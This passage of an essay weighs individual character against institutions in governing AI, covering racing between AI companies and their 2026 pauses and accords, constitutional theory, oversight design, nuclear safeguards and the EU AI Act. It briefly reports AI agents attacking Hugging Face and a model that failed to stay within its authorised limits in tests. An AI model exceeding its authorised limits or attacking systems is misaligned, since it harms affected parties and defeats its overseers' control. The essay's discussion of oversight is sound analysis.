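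*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), a later version of the paper, proposes a principle of conformity, which would discourage people from acting alone. Schubert writes that a group can put this into practice by agreeing on a procedure for deciding together, discussing the matter before anyone acts, or making it a norm to defer to the others' beliefs or actions. If a developer thinks a model is safe but nine equally well-informed colleagues think it is dangerous, she should suspect that she is wrong.

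An example with invented numbers shows how much averaging people's judgements can help. Suppose a step would do one unit of harm, and people's estimates of its value follow a bell curve around the truth with a standard deviation of one unit. About 16% of people will wrongly think the step does good. If ten people decide separately, there is an 82% chance that at least one of them will act. If they average their estimates and act only when the average is positive, the chance is less than 0.1%. But averaging cancels only the errors that differ from person to person, so it will not remove an error that all ten make because they rely on the same flawed safety test.

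Giving everyone a veto would be a worse solution. Suppose the step would do one unit of good instead. About 84% of people would support it, but the chance that all ten would is only 18%, so the most pessimistic person would usually block a useful step.

Deference also has drawbacks, because the lone dissenter is sometimes right. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay defending unilateral action, notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle. A rule against acting alone would have silenced some whistleblowers we now admire.

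The case for deference is strongest when an action can't be undone. A company can answer a whistleblower who is wrong about it, but a developer who publishes a model that anyone can download can't recall the copies if it turns out to be dangerous.

The unilateralist's curse is a particular problem for people who hope that virtue will keep us safe. Courage and confidence in their own conscience helped people defy Milgram's experimenter, but the same qualities could lead a sincere developer to release a model against everyone else's advice. She also needs humility and a way to find out what others think, which may not be available when rival companies keep their models secret.

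Companies in a race may already agree that racing is dangerous, so deferring to the group's judgement does not solve the problem. They need assurance that the others will hold back. That assurance does not solve the unilateralist's curse, because a person who thinks her step will benefit everyone has no reason to wait for others to refrain.

### Promises and pauses in 2026

The clearest example of the race in 2026 is Anthropic's February rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it sets itself for developing powerful models. The company dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

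A caring company that distrusted its rivals would make the same decision as a selfish one, so we can infer little from it about the consciences of the people who made it. The decision does show that a voluntary promise can fail just when competition makes it most useful, and only the company that made this promise could enforce it.

Other events in 2026 are more encouraging. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused for two weeks some of the training that prepares its latest models for release, as it explains in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, which it says came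 at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

These decisions show that companies can slow down without waiting for everyone else. The payoff table is too simple, because it includes only two choices and makes slowing down alone a disaster. A real company can pause for two weeks and lose only part of its lead.

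The summer's pauses are weaker evidence of conscience, because they came after embarrassing incidents, when lawmakers and customers were watching. A model that ignores its limits is also a bad product, so even a selfish company might hold it back. The interruption was also short. Zvi notes in *AI #195* that OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by 19 November.

Anthropic's treatment of its Mythos model may be better evidence of conscience. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, reports Amodei as saying that the company held Mythos back from February to June. He thought the company had probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result. If so, Anthropic was giving up much of its lead for safety in the same months that it dropped its pledge. However, this is Amodei's own account, given months after the event.

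### What worried insiders asked for

Some employees objected publicly; many signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, and others resigned. Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, left Anthropic in September. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) quotes him accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives". According to Zvi, he later pledged to donate his equity. Benton said he was leaving to hold AI companies accountable.

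Self-interest does not easily explain these resignations, so they are good evidence that some people in the industry act on their consciences. But Anthropic continued to develop AI after the resignations. A resignation can warn the public and make it harder for a company to recruit, but it can also leave the company with less cautious staff. If the people most worried about a technology leave or refuse to join, those who remain will tend to think it is safe. The unilateralist's curse may therefore begin with career choices, before anyone decides whether to release a model.

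Employees give up less by signing a letter than by resigning, and each takes a smaller risk when many sign together. But if they keep working, the letter can slow things down only by changing what managers or governments do.

People can also be sincerely worried about AI and still speed up the race to build it. Tahiti Infos' *Le patron d’Anthropic se défend de vouloir “céder le libre arbitre humain” à l’IA* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who has a senior safety role at Anthropic, wrote in September that he and others sincerely believed AI could kill everyone. The article also reports that Anthropic told investors that each version of Claude directly speeds up the development of the next.

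In September, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which linked to the website of the *Pacing the Frontier* letter. He was worried by the attack on Hugging Face and by recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build more capable AI. He argued that a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers, but that an extra year or two would now be very valuable.

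He proposed three steps, but Anthropic could take only the first by itself. First, it would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so they could check whether the company kept its safety commitments. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China.

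Antitrust laws restrict agreements between competitors, so AI companies could break the law by agreeing to slow down. The Associated Press reports that Amodei suggested government waivers to allow such coordination. Even if the heads of all the companies were honest and fully trusted one another, they might need a waiver before they could agree to slow down.

Amodei's motives are open to question because his company had so much to gain. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but observes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. The company in the lead may benefit from a slowdown that stops others from catching up. Karpf thinks that the industry should not regulate itself and that we should stop entrusting so much power to Amodei, however sincere he may be. Amodei gave this view some support in January,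 when he wrote that AI companies were the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026).

A policy can benefit both Anthropic and the public, so Amodei's interests are not a good reason to dismiss his proposal. But people who trusted his character would still need a way to check his company's conduct, and the first step he proposes is meant to provide one.

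### A voluntary accord

On 29 September, two weeks after President Trump dismissed calls for new guardrails, his administration announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Six companies signed it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President Vance used the announcement to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

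Trump then created a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, as Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reports. On 3 December, members of the government's AI task force met Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists what the companies agreed:

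- By 31 December 2026, they will form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of their models.
- By the same day, they will announce a process for making sure that models do not get into computer systems in unexpected ways.
- By 31 January 2027, they will have minimum standards for their internal controls.
- They will also aim to have an independent committee of the board meet by that date to review whether the company is complying.

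The dates make the accord more useful, because anyone can ask in January whether a company has hired its auditor. The auditor might also find careless mistakes like the one that gave OpenAI's agents impossible tasks. But a company could keep all four commitments and still develop AI as fast as possible.

The accord could still help with the race by building trust. If auditors report honestly and rivals can see the findings, each company will have more reason to believe the others are taking care. In the payoff table, this would raise *q* without changing the payoffs. That would be enough to keep companies that care about the total payoff from racing, but a selfish company would still prefer to race. The accord also leaves out Chinese companies and any American company that did not sign.

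### A six-week delay

On 30 November, in the second part of his essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News reports that the company has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to safety work and is moving more than 100 other employees. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it in research to make later models more capable.

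According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This seems fair, since a company three months ahead gives up nearly half its lead by waiting six weeks. He also says that no safety incident caused the delay. If that is true, the delay is better evidence of conscience than the summer's pauses, because the company acted before something went wrong.

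In November, Anthropic presented a delay as leadership on safety, but Tech Trenches is unconvinced. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date, and the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough for training to begin. In October, it had already told investors that it was delaying the training of a new model by more than a month, and listed the delay as a business risk. Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic did postpone something, but notes that it released two new models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, ten days before its shares began trading.

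Anthropic might reply that it promised to slow progress, not to stop selling products. But rivals have little reason to join a pause they cannot verify, even if it is genuine. Google did not wait, and released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker.

OpenAI described the same difficulty. According to NDTV Profit, it complained that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. In *People must remain in control of the future*, also published on 30 November, OpenAI's leaders propose limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. A company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) explains that shared standards would keep careful companies from falling behind.

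OpenAI has proposed limiting how far AI can surpass people, but it does not say who would check that companies respect the limits or what would happen if one did not, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. OpenAI wants to measure capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of text, but its chief scientist admits that this measure is hard to compare between companies. Two honest companies could therefore disagree about whether one of them had crossed a threshold.

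The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that in June Amodei asked for compulsory tests by outside experts and for a government power to block dangerous models. He now also wants Congress to require every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors, so that people have time to study the model. Zvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes Amodei's explanation for wanting a law, which is that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

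A penalty would change the payoff table. Suppose a law took 4 points from any company that raced. Company A would then get 1 by racing if B slowed down and −1 if B raced. By slowing down, it would get 4 and 0 in the same two cases, so even a selfish company that trusted nobody would slow down. A regulator who can block a model could also reduce the unilateralist's curse, because the most optimistic developer would no longer decide alone. These benefits depend on the regulator judging well, and they don't apply to companies the law can't reach.

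Others want to go further than Amodei, who considers a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, and Senator Sanders have proposed a ban on superintelligence. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Casar's response to Amodei's essay: "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better." Casar and Amodei disagree about how dangerous it is to continue, but neither thinks the companies' good intentions are enough. Many of the industry's most worried insiders agree and are asking for coordination or binding rules.

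### Why somebody has to go first

Defenders of character can reply that somebody has to propose rules and agreements, and that companies will not join an agreement with rivals they expect to cheat. If everyone waits for a law before behaving well, there may never be one. Amodei makes a related point in his September essay, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He argues that laws take time and AI is advancing quickly, so companies should set standards together in the meantime.

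The payoff table supports this reply if the companies choose one after the other. Suppose both care about the total, and A slows down first where B can see it. B then knows what A has done and will slow down too, because the total will be 8 instead of 5. A can foresee this, so it is willing to go first. This lets companies that care about the total avoid a race that distrust would have caused. But if B cares only about itself, it will race, and A will get 0.

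Some evidence suggests that companies follow a good example. Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026) reports that on the day Amodei promised to admit outside evaluators, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that OpenAI would do the same. Amodei describes a similar effect in hiring. When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top", and it does not require the other companies to be virtuous, since they also want to hire good people.

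Amodei admits this works best for the leading company, and that staying ahead speeds up the whole field. Zvi concludes that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He considers this a bad trade because he thinks even Anthropic's safety practices are badly inadequate. He also reports that companies have not given evaluators everything employees can see, partly to protect trade secrets. Letting in evaluators is an improvement, but promising access was easier for OpenAI than matching a long delay would be.

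Dealing with each other repeatedly could help even selfish companies cooperate. Suppose A and B repeatedly face the choice in the table, and each will slow down until the other races, then race in every later round. A company that breaks the agreement gains one point now (5 instead of 4) but loses one point in every later round (3 instead of 4). It does at least as well by keeping the agreement if there is always at least a 50% chance of another round. Each company must also be able to see what the other did, which is another reason to want evaluators.

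This kind of cooperation becomes fragile if the companies think the race will soon be over. A company that expects the first superintelligence to give its owner a permanent advantage has little reason to fear what its rivals will do afterwards. To keep cooperating, it would need to care about the others or face a penalty it could not escape. Good character would then matter most when a company had the most to lose by keeping its promise, and a single company without good character could restart the race.

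## What institutions add and what they need from people

A law that bound every AI company could stop a careless one from restarting the race. According to the fifth premise, however, rules and technical measures cannot replace good character, because they lag behind the technology, their designers cannot foresee every case, and they depend on people anyway. The designers of modern constitutions had a similar problem, because they wanted to restrain rulers they would never meet and whose schemes they could not predict. Some concluded that a constitution should work even if the rulers were scoundrels.

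### Governing knaves and devils

In *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741), the Scottish philosopher David Hume defends the maxim that anyone designing a government should assume every man is a knave who cares only about his private interest, and should make that interest lead him to serve the public. Supporters of this maxim say that we have no security if our liberty depends on the goodwill of our rulers.

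Hume admits that the maxim is "false in fact", since most people are not knaves, but he still thinks it is right for politics because people behave worse in groups. Someone acting alone worries about his honour, but in a party he can count on his side's approval for whatever helps it, and he soon learns to ignore everyone else's complaints. An assembly also decides by majority, so once self-interest sways the majority, the assembly acts as if it had no honest members. Similarly, an engineer who would never lie to a friend might leave a bad test result out of a report if her whole team wanted to launch the product.

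In *The Federalist 51* (1788), a defence of the proposed American constitution, James Madison explains how to build a government on this assumption. He writes that "if men were angels, no government would be necessary". Since they are not, he argues, each branch needs the legal means to resist the others, and its members need a personal motive to do so. They should therefore owe neither their appointments nor their salaries to another branch. If a president tries to take over a decision that belongs to Congress, its members stand to lose influence, so even the self-interested ones have a reason to object.

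This answers part of the fifth premise. The design gives somebody a reason to object to whatever abuse occurs, so nobody has to foresee it or keep a list of forbidden acts up to date.

The White House accord on AI is weak by Madison's standard because each company hires its own external auditor, and so controls both the appointment and the fee. A regulator could instead assign the auditors and pay them from a levy on the whole industry, so that they wouldn't lose work or pay for reporting bad news.

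Legal powers can achieve very little when few influential people have a motive to support their use. In November 2023, OpenAI's board used its legal power to dismiss Sam Altman. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and within five days the company had agreed to take him back. Whether or not the board had judged him correctly, it could not make its decision last because so few people with influence over the company had an interest in supporting it.

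In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), the German philosopher Immanuel Kant goes further than Madison and claims that even a "nation of devils" could establish a state, provided they were intelligent. Each devil wants laws that protect him and secretly wants to exempt himself from them. The constitution must make their selfish aims block one another, so that they behave in public as if they had no bad intentions.

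Kant also thinks that a good constitution comes first and the moral education of the people follows from it, which reverses the priority claim. He argues that everyone believes they would respect other people's rights if they could be sure others would respect theirs, and that a government partly provides this assurance. The companies that cared about the total payoff were in the same position. They raced only because they expected others to race, so a law that held the others back would let these companies act on the good intentions they already had.

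Publicity is another of Kant's safeguards. He considers a plan unjust if it can succeed only in secret because everyone would resist it if they knew. An AI company that means to skip a promised safety test fails this condition, since announcing the plan would bring in regulators and drive away customers. A regulator who inspects companies without warning passes, because she can announce the policy while keeping the dates secret. But Kant warns that being able to announce a plan doesn't make it just. Those with enough power don't need to hide their plans, so publicity restrains a small company better than a dominant one.

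Laws also outlast the people who apply them. In a footnote, Kant points out that two excellent Roman emperors, Titus and Marcus Aurelius, had terrible successors, Domitian and Commodus. A good ruler therefore doesn't prove that the system that produced him is good. The same objection applies to Donald Trump's claim that AI needs only a strong and smart president. Kant thinks that giving the job to a philosopher would not solve the problem either, because "holding power unavoidably corrupts the free judgment of reason".

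### Institutionalised distrust

Johann Laux's *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023) applies this tradition to the people who oversee AI. Institutionalised distrust means designing oversight on the assumption that overseers may be incompetent or badly motivated.

Laux distinguishes overseers by whether they can affect a decision before it is final. A first-degree overseer can affect it, like a radiologist who decides how to interpret a scan tool's score. A developer may also count as one if she sets the score at which a fully automatic system acts. A second-degree overseer reviews or audits the decision afterwards, or hears an appeal. Either kind can fail through lack of competence or bad incentives, so there are four possible problems. The examples in the table are from an imaginary hospital.

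| | First-degree: a radiologist | Second-degree: an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of competence | She cannot tell a wrong score from a right one | He knows too little statistics to notice the tool's decline |
| Bad incentives | Her manager rewards her for clearing the queue | He wants the hospital to hire him again |

Laux proposes six remedies and expects three of them to help with all four problems. The first is justification. Before a public body relies on human oversight, it should show that the oversight works, ideally by testing it. The second is transparency about how people oversee the system and how well, in terms ordinary citizens can follow. The third is accountability, which means that people harmed by a decision can complain or appeal, and perhaps sue a negligent overseer.

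The other three are less certain. Rotating auditors keeps them from becoming too friendly with a client, but each new auditor has to learn the system. Limiting the powers of each oversight body stops any one of them from controlling everything. Laux suggests that competition between oversight providers could help here, as competition between Airbus and Boeing produced different approaches to cockpit automation. That seems optimistic if companies choose their own auditors, since a lenient auditor would win more clients.

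The last remedy is group decision-making. Bribing a jury of twelve is harder than bribing one judge, so groups should help with bad incentives. Laux is less sure that they help with competence, and the mammogram experiment suggests he is right. Majority voting improves accuracy when each judge is more likely to be right than wrong, but reduces it when each is more likely to be wrong. In the experiment, very experienced readers were correct 45.5% of the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. If three such readers judged independently, the chance that at least two were correct would be about 43%. For inexperienced readers, who were correct 19.8% of the time, it would be about 10%.

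Laux expects all six remedies to improve overseers' incentives but is more doubtful that they will improve competence. He bases these predictions on political theory and has not measured the effects. If he is right, institutionalised distrust will do more about overseers who are lazy or have conflicts of interest than about the honest pilots and doctors in the experiments, who made mistakes by following a machine while trying to do well.

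He also hopes to increase public trust. He borrows the sociologist Piotr Sztompka's idea that people can trust a democracy because they don't have to rely on their rulers' goodness. A patient may trust her radiologist more if she knows somebody audits the diagnoses. But the radiologist may take the audit to mean that the hospital thinks she is careless.

### When distrust makes people worse

The economist Samuel Bowles thinks that Hume's maxim can do harm. His 2016 book is called *The Moral Economy: Why Good Incentives Are No Substitute for Good Citizens*. According to Boston Review's review of the same title, he argues that people regularly act from ethical motives, and that policies which rely only on self-interest can "crowd out" these motives and eventually erode them. The damage comes mainly from what incentives imply. People can take a fine or a bonus to mean that their employer considers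 them lazy, or that nobody expects them to care about the public good. Bowles quotes the economist Bruno Frey's warning that a constitution for knaves may produce knaves.

The most famous evidence comes from ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to stay behind when parents collected their children late. *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) describes what happened when some of the centres began to charge for this. For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted late parents. Six centres then introduced a fine of 10 shekels, less than $3, for each child whose parent was more than ten minutes late. The other four served as a comparison. Twelve weeks later, the six centres abolished the fine.

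Lateness rose under the fine, to about twice its earlier level by Bowles's account, and did not fall when the fine ended. The usual explanation, as Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues summarise it in *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, is that the fine worked like a price and turned the extra care into something parents could buy. Parents who used to feel guilty about keeping a teacher waiting could now feel that they had paid for her time, and the guilt did not return when the fine was abolished.

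Another review of the book, the Financial Times' *The Moral Economy*, describes a similar case in which a fire department changed its sick-day policy so that absences cost firefighters money. Working over the holidays had been a duty, but many firefighters now decided that staying home was worth the money.

Self-interest could also explain the Haifa result. Gneezy and Rustichini point out that the original arrangement did not specify what would happen if parents kept coming late, and that a penalty can change what people know. Some parents may have feared that the centre would expel their child, and the small fine showed them that it would not. A purely selfish parent who learned this would also come late more often, and would continue after the fine ended. The experiment therefore does not prove that the fine weakened anyone's conscience, and Bowles accepts that other interpretations are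 possible.

The evidence has other limits. The researchers had only a weekly figure for each centre, so nobody can tell whether many parents were occasionally late or a few were constantly late. The fine was also very small, and a large one might have worked. When a French city fined late parents, lateness did not rise as it had in Haifa. The city had involved parents in planning the fine and explained how much trouble their lateness caused the staff. It charged parents more if they were later or had higher incomes, and it could exclude children as a last resort. The policy's success fits Bowles's view that the message matters, but the threat of exclusion would also have deterred selfish parents.

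Whether a fine reduces lateness may depend on how many parents are selfish. Suppose that honest parents are late on 5% of days and selfish parents on 30%, and that a fine makes both groups treat lateness as something they have paid for, so that everyone is late on 20% of days. The fine then doubles lateness from 10% to 20% if 80% of parents are honest, but reduces it from 25% to 20% if only 20% are. With these invented numbers, the fine increases lateness whenever more than 40% of parents are honest.

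The harm from lateness depends on how people behave on average, though, while some AI risks depend on a single person. If one person with access to a dangerous model could cause a catastrophe by stealing it, a company has to design its security for the worst employee, even if this offends the others. Bowles's warning is more useful for everyday oversight. If a hospital fined radiologists for each error they missed, they might weigh the fine against the effort of looking carefully. Discussing each missed error with them would also hold them responsible, but without putting a price on carelessness. Pilots who felt more accountable for their use of automation checked it more often, so accountability does not always weaken good motives.

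Kant's prediction that law encourages morality is compatible with Bowles's view because they have different situations in mind. Kant is thinking of a law that assures people that others will behave, while Bowles is thinking of a penalty that implies they themselves will not. A compulsory waiting period for every AI company would be the first kind. A careful company would have little reason to resent it, because it would mainly hold back rivals.

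Bowles is also less hostile to incentives than his subtitle suggests. Kranton (2019), reviewing the book, reports that its final chapters describe how policymakers can make incentives and social norms complement each other. Bowles's argument is therefore a good reason to design rules carefully, but it does not support the idea that good citizens could do without them.

### Who inspects the inspectors

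Every safeguard needs somebody to run it, and that person may be dishonest too. Kant described this problem in *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View* (1784). He argued that people abuse their freedom, so they need a master to make them obey the law, but the master is also human and needs a master himself, and so on without end. He concluded that no complete solution is possible, because nobody can build anything perfectly straight from wood as crooked as human beings. He thought a tolerable solution requires the right idea of a constitution, long experience and, beyond both, a good will ready to accept it.

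This is hard to reconcile with the nation of devils he described eleven years later. A devil who became a judge would sell his verdicts whenever the bribe was worth the risk, and the police, who would also be devils, would want a share of the money. Perhaps devils could maintain a good constitution once enough of them feared the others, but it is unclear why the first officials would enforce it.

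Applying a rule takes judgement, and so does applying any further rule about how to use it. Kant, in *On the Common Saying* (1793), mentions doctors and lawyers who did well in their studies but are at a loss when they have to give an expert opinion, because they lack judgement. Suppose a hospital tells its radiologists to override the scan tool when a patient's symptoms contradict its score. Somebody must decide which symptoms count, so the hospital adds a list that includes slurred speech. Then somebody must decide whether a patient is slurring her words or is only very tired. The hospital could write a rule about that too, but a person would still have to judge whether it fits the case.

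Technical measures also depend on the honesty of the engineers who build them. For years, Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect government emissions tests and to control their emissions fully only during those tests. Researchers at West Virginia University helped to expose this by measuring emissions on the road, and the company admitted it in 2015.

So institutions and technical measures do depend on people, but this does not establish the substitution claim. Choosing people for their character leads to the same regress, because somebody has to recognise the wise candidates, and somebody has to choose the person who does that.

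The regress does support the claim that institutions and individual character complement each other, and simple arithmetic shows how. Suppose one inspector in five would take a bribe. A company with a single inspector has a 20% chance of getting one it can corrupt. If there are three independent inspectors, any of whom can raise the alarm, the company has to corrupt all three, and the chance that it can is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. A single inspector would have to be 25 times less likely to take a bribe to offer the same protection. But if four in five would take a bribe, having three inspectors lowers the chance only from 80% to 51%, so adding inspectors helps much less when few of them are honest.

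Madison's design also has the branches check one another in a circle, with the voters as what he calls the primary control, so the regress doesn't end with a master whom nobody checks. The design still needs virtue. In *The Federalist 55*, published later the same month, he writes that republican government presupposes good qualities in people more than any other form does. Hume's main example also needs some honest men. The House of Commons could have seized all power by withholding money from the Crown. Hume thinks it refrained because the Crown had attractive jobs to offer its members, but only with help from "the honest and disinterested part of the house".

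A good institution can also shift the need for character to people who are better placed to meet it. A scan tool that stops when an image is unsuitable protects the patients of careless radiologists, but only because its engineers built and tested it carefully. There are far fewer of these engineers than radiologists, they have months rather than minutes to do their work, and colleagues can check it before any patient depends on it.

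### How governments guard nuclear weapons

Governments combine the two approaches most clearly with nuclear weapons, where a single failure could kill millions of people. The United States uses coded locks, a two-person rule and personnel screening, and it gives the president sole authority to order a nuclear attack.

In 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe. Without the code, a thief or a rebellious officer cannot arm the weapon. The lock works regardless of that person's character, but the people in charge can defeat its purpose. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, claimed that for years the unlocking code for Minuteman missiles was eight zeros, because commanders feared that a real code would delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this.

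Britain relied more on character. The BBC's *Newsnight* reported in 2007 that the Royal Navy had resisted coded locks in the 1960s, saying it would be "invidious to suggest" that its officers might defy orders. This is Bowles's point about insulting honest people, and the Navy may have been right about its officers. But a lock is a very small burden on an honest officer, and a single officer who defied orders could have caused a catastrophe.

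The two-person rule means that nobody works alone with a nuclear weapon. In an American missile launch centre, two officers must turn their keys together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. Suppose one officer in a thousand would launch without an order, and pairs form at random. The chance that both officers in a pair would do so is one in a million. If screening removes nine out of ten such officers, the chance falls to one in a hundred million. Screening therefore reduces the risk from a pair by a factor of a hundred, compared with ten for a single officer, although the two-person rule has already removed most of the danger.

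The rule is less useful when everyone makes the same mistake. In August 2007, crews at an American air base in North Dakota loaded six cruise missiles onto a bomber without realising that they carried nuclear warheads. The bomber flew them to Louisiana, and about 36 hours passed before anyone noticed. Several people were supposed to check the missiles, and none did so properly.

Of these safeguards, screening comes closest to testing character. Under the Personnel Reliability Program, commanders and medical staff look for signs such as drug use, mental illness and untrustworthiness, both before and while people work with nuclear weapons. The programme can remove people who are visibly unfit, but it cannot guarantee that the rest are honest. In 2014 the Air Force suspended about 90 missile officers in an investigation into cheating on proficiency tests. An incentive meant to make officers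 careful had led to the cheating. Deborah Lee James, the secretary of the Air Force, said that officers had felt driven to score 100%, rather than just pass, because commanders used the results to decide promotions.

"Reliability" here also has the narrow meaning of carrying out a genuine launch order. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training as a launch officer, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later forced him out. It had a serious reason, because officers who stop to question orders might fail to respond to a real attack, and an enemy who expected this might be more willing to attack. But a system that selects for prompt obedience will tend to exclude people like Stanislav Petrov, who doubted his instruments.

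The US president can order the use of nuclear weapons without anyone else's consent. He identifies himself with codes from a card, but the codes don't show whether he has judged the situation correctly. The defence secretary cannot veto the order, and only voters screen the president.

| Safeguard | Failure it covers | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Coded lock | A thief or rebel tries to arm a weapon | Misuse by those who have the code |
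| Two-person rule | One person is malicious or careless | Two people conspire or make the same mistake |
| Screening | An unfit person shows signs of it | Hidden or sudden unfitness, and the president's |
| President's sole authority | The military acts alone, or a group decides too slowly | The president's own bad judgement |

The last arrangement has good reasons behind it, because it keeps the decision away from the military and a missile from Russia could arrive in about 30 minutes, too soon for a committee to decide. But they do not justify letting the president *start* a nuclear war alone, when there would usually be time to consult. Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu have proposed a law that would forbid a nuclear first strike unless Congress had declared war and authorised the strike.

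At present, only the character of the people around the president could fill the gap. James Schlesinger, Richard Nixon's defence secretary, later said that in Nixon's last days in office he had told commanders to check any unusual order with him first, though no law gave him a veto. In 2017 Robert Kehler, a retired general who had commanded America's nuclear forces, told a Senate committee that officers could refuse an illegal order, but when a senator asked what would happen next, he said he did not know exactly.

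Suppose each presidential term carries a 1% chance that a president will order an unjustified first strike. Over twenty terms, the chance of at least one such order is about 18%. If a second official also had to agree, and would wrongly agree one time in ten, that chance would fall to about 2%. These numbers are invented, but they show how a small risk in each term grows large over many terms.

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that human beings, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This rules out a launch by a faulty machine, but it does not settle how many people should have to agree to one. An AI company could similarly protect its most powerful model with access codes, two-person approval and background checks, and still let its chief executive decide alone to release it. Those safeguards would confirm that the order came from her, but they would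 not stop it if she judged badly.

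## How the law divides the task between people and systems

An AI company can decide for itself whether two people must approve the release of a model, but the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires human oversight of high-risk systems. These include systems that sort job applicants, assess creditworthiness or help to run critical infrastructure, as well as many that form part of regulated products. A hospital's scan tool would normally be high-risk because it is a medical device that an outside body must assess before it goes on sale.

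The Act gives most duties to the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it professionally. In this case the provider is the company that makes the scan tool, and the deployer is the hospital that employs the radiologist.

### The machine, the organisation and the person

Article 14 is mainly about the machine. The provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The purpose is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. So far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

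- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar.

For the scan tool, this might mean a warning about blurred images, a list of the kinds of patients the company tested it on, and an easy way to reject a score.

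Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that matches faces in a crowd with a list of names. Before the deployer acts on a match, at least two competent, trained and authorised people must each verify it separately. Separate checks are important because two people who check a match together may each leave the work to the other. But EU or national law can waive the rule for police, border, migration and asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate, so it may not apply where a false match could lead to an arrest.

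Under Article 26, the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its automatic records for at least six months, and suspend its use if it seems to present a risk. The deployer must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 4 deals with AI literacy, the knowledge and skills people need to use AI sensibly, and covers all AI systems, including those that are not high-risk.

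| What the duty concerns | Who must comply | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| The machine | Provider | People can understand, override and stop it (Article 14) |
| The organisation | Deployer | Monitor the system, keep records, suspend it if necessary (Article 26) |
| The person | Deployer | Choose competent overseers and give them training, authority and support (Article 26) |
| The person | Provider and deployer | Help staff to develop AI literacy (Article 4) |

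The AI Act places none of these duties on the radiologist herself. It makes her employer responsible for putting a suitable person in the post, though she may have other duties under her contract or the rules of her profession.

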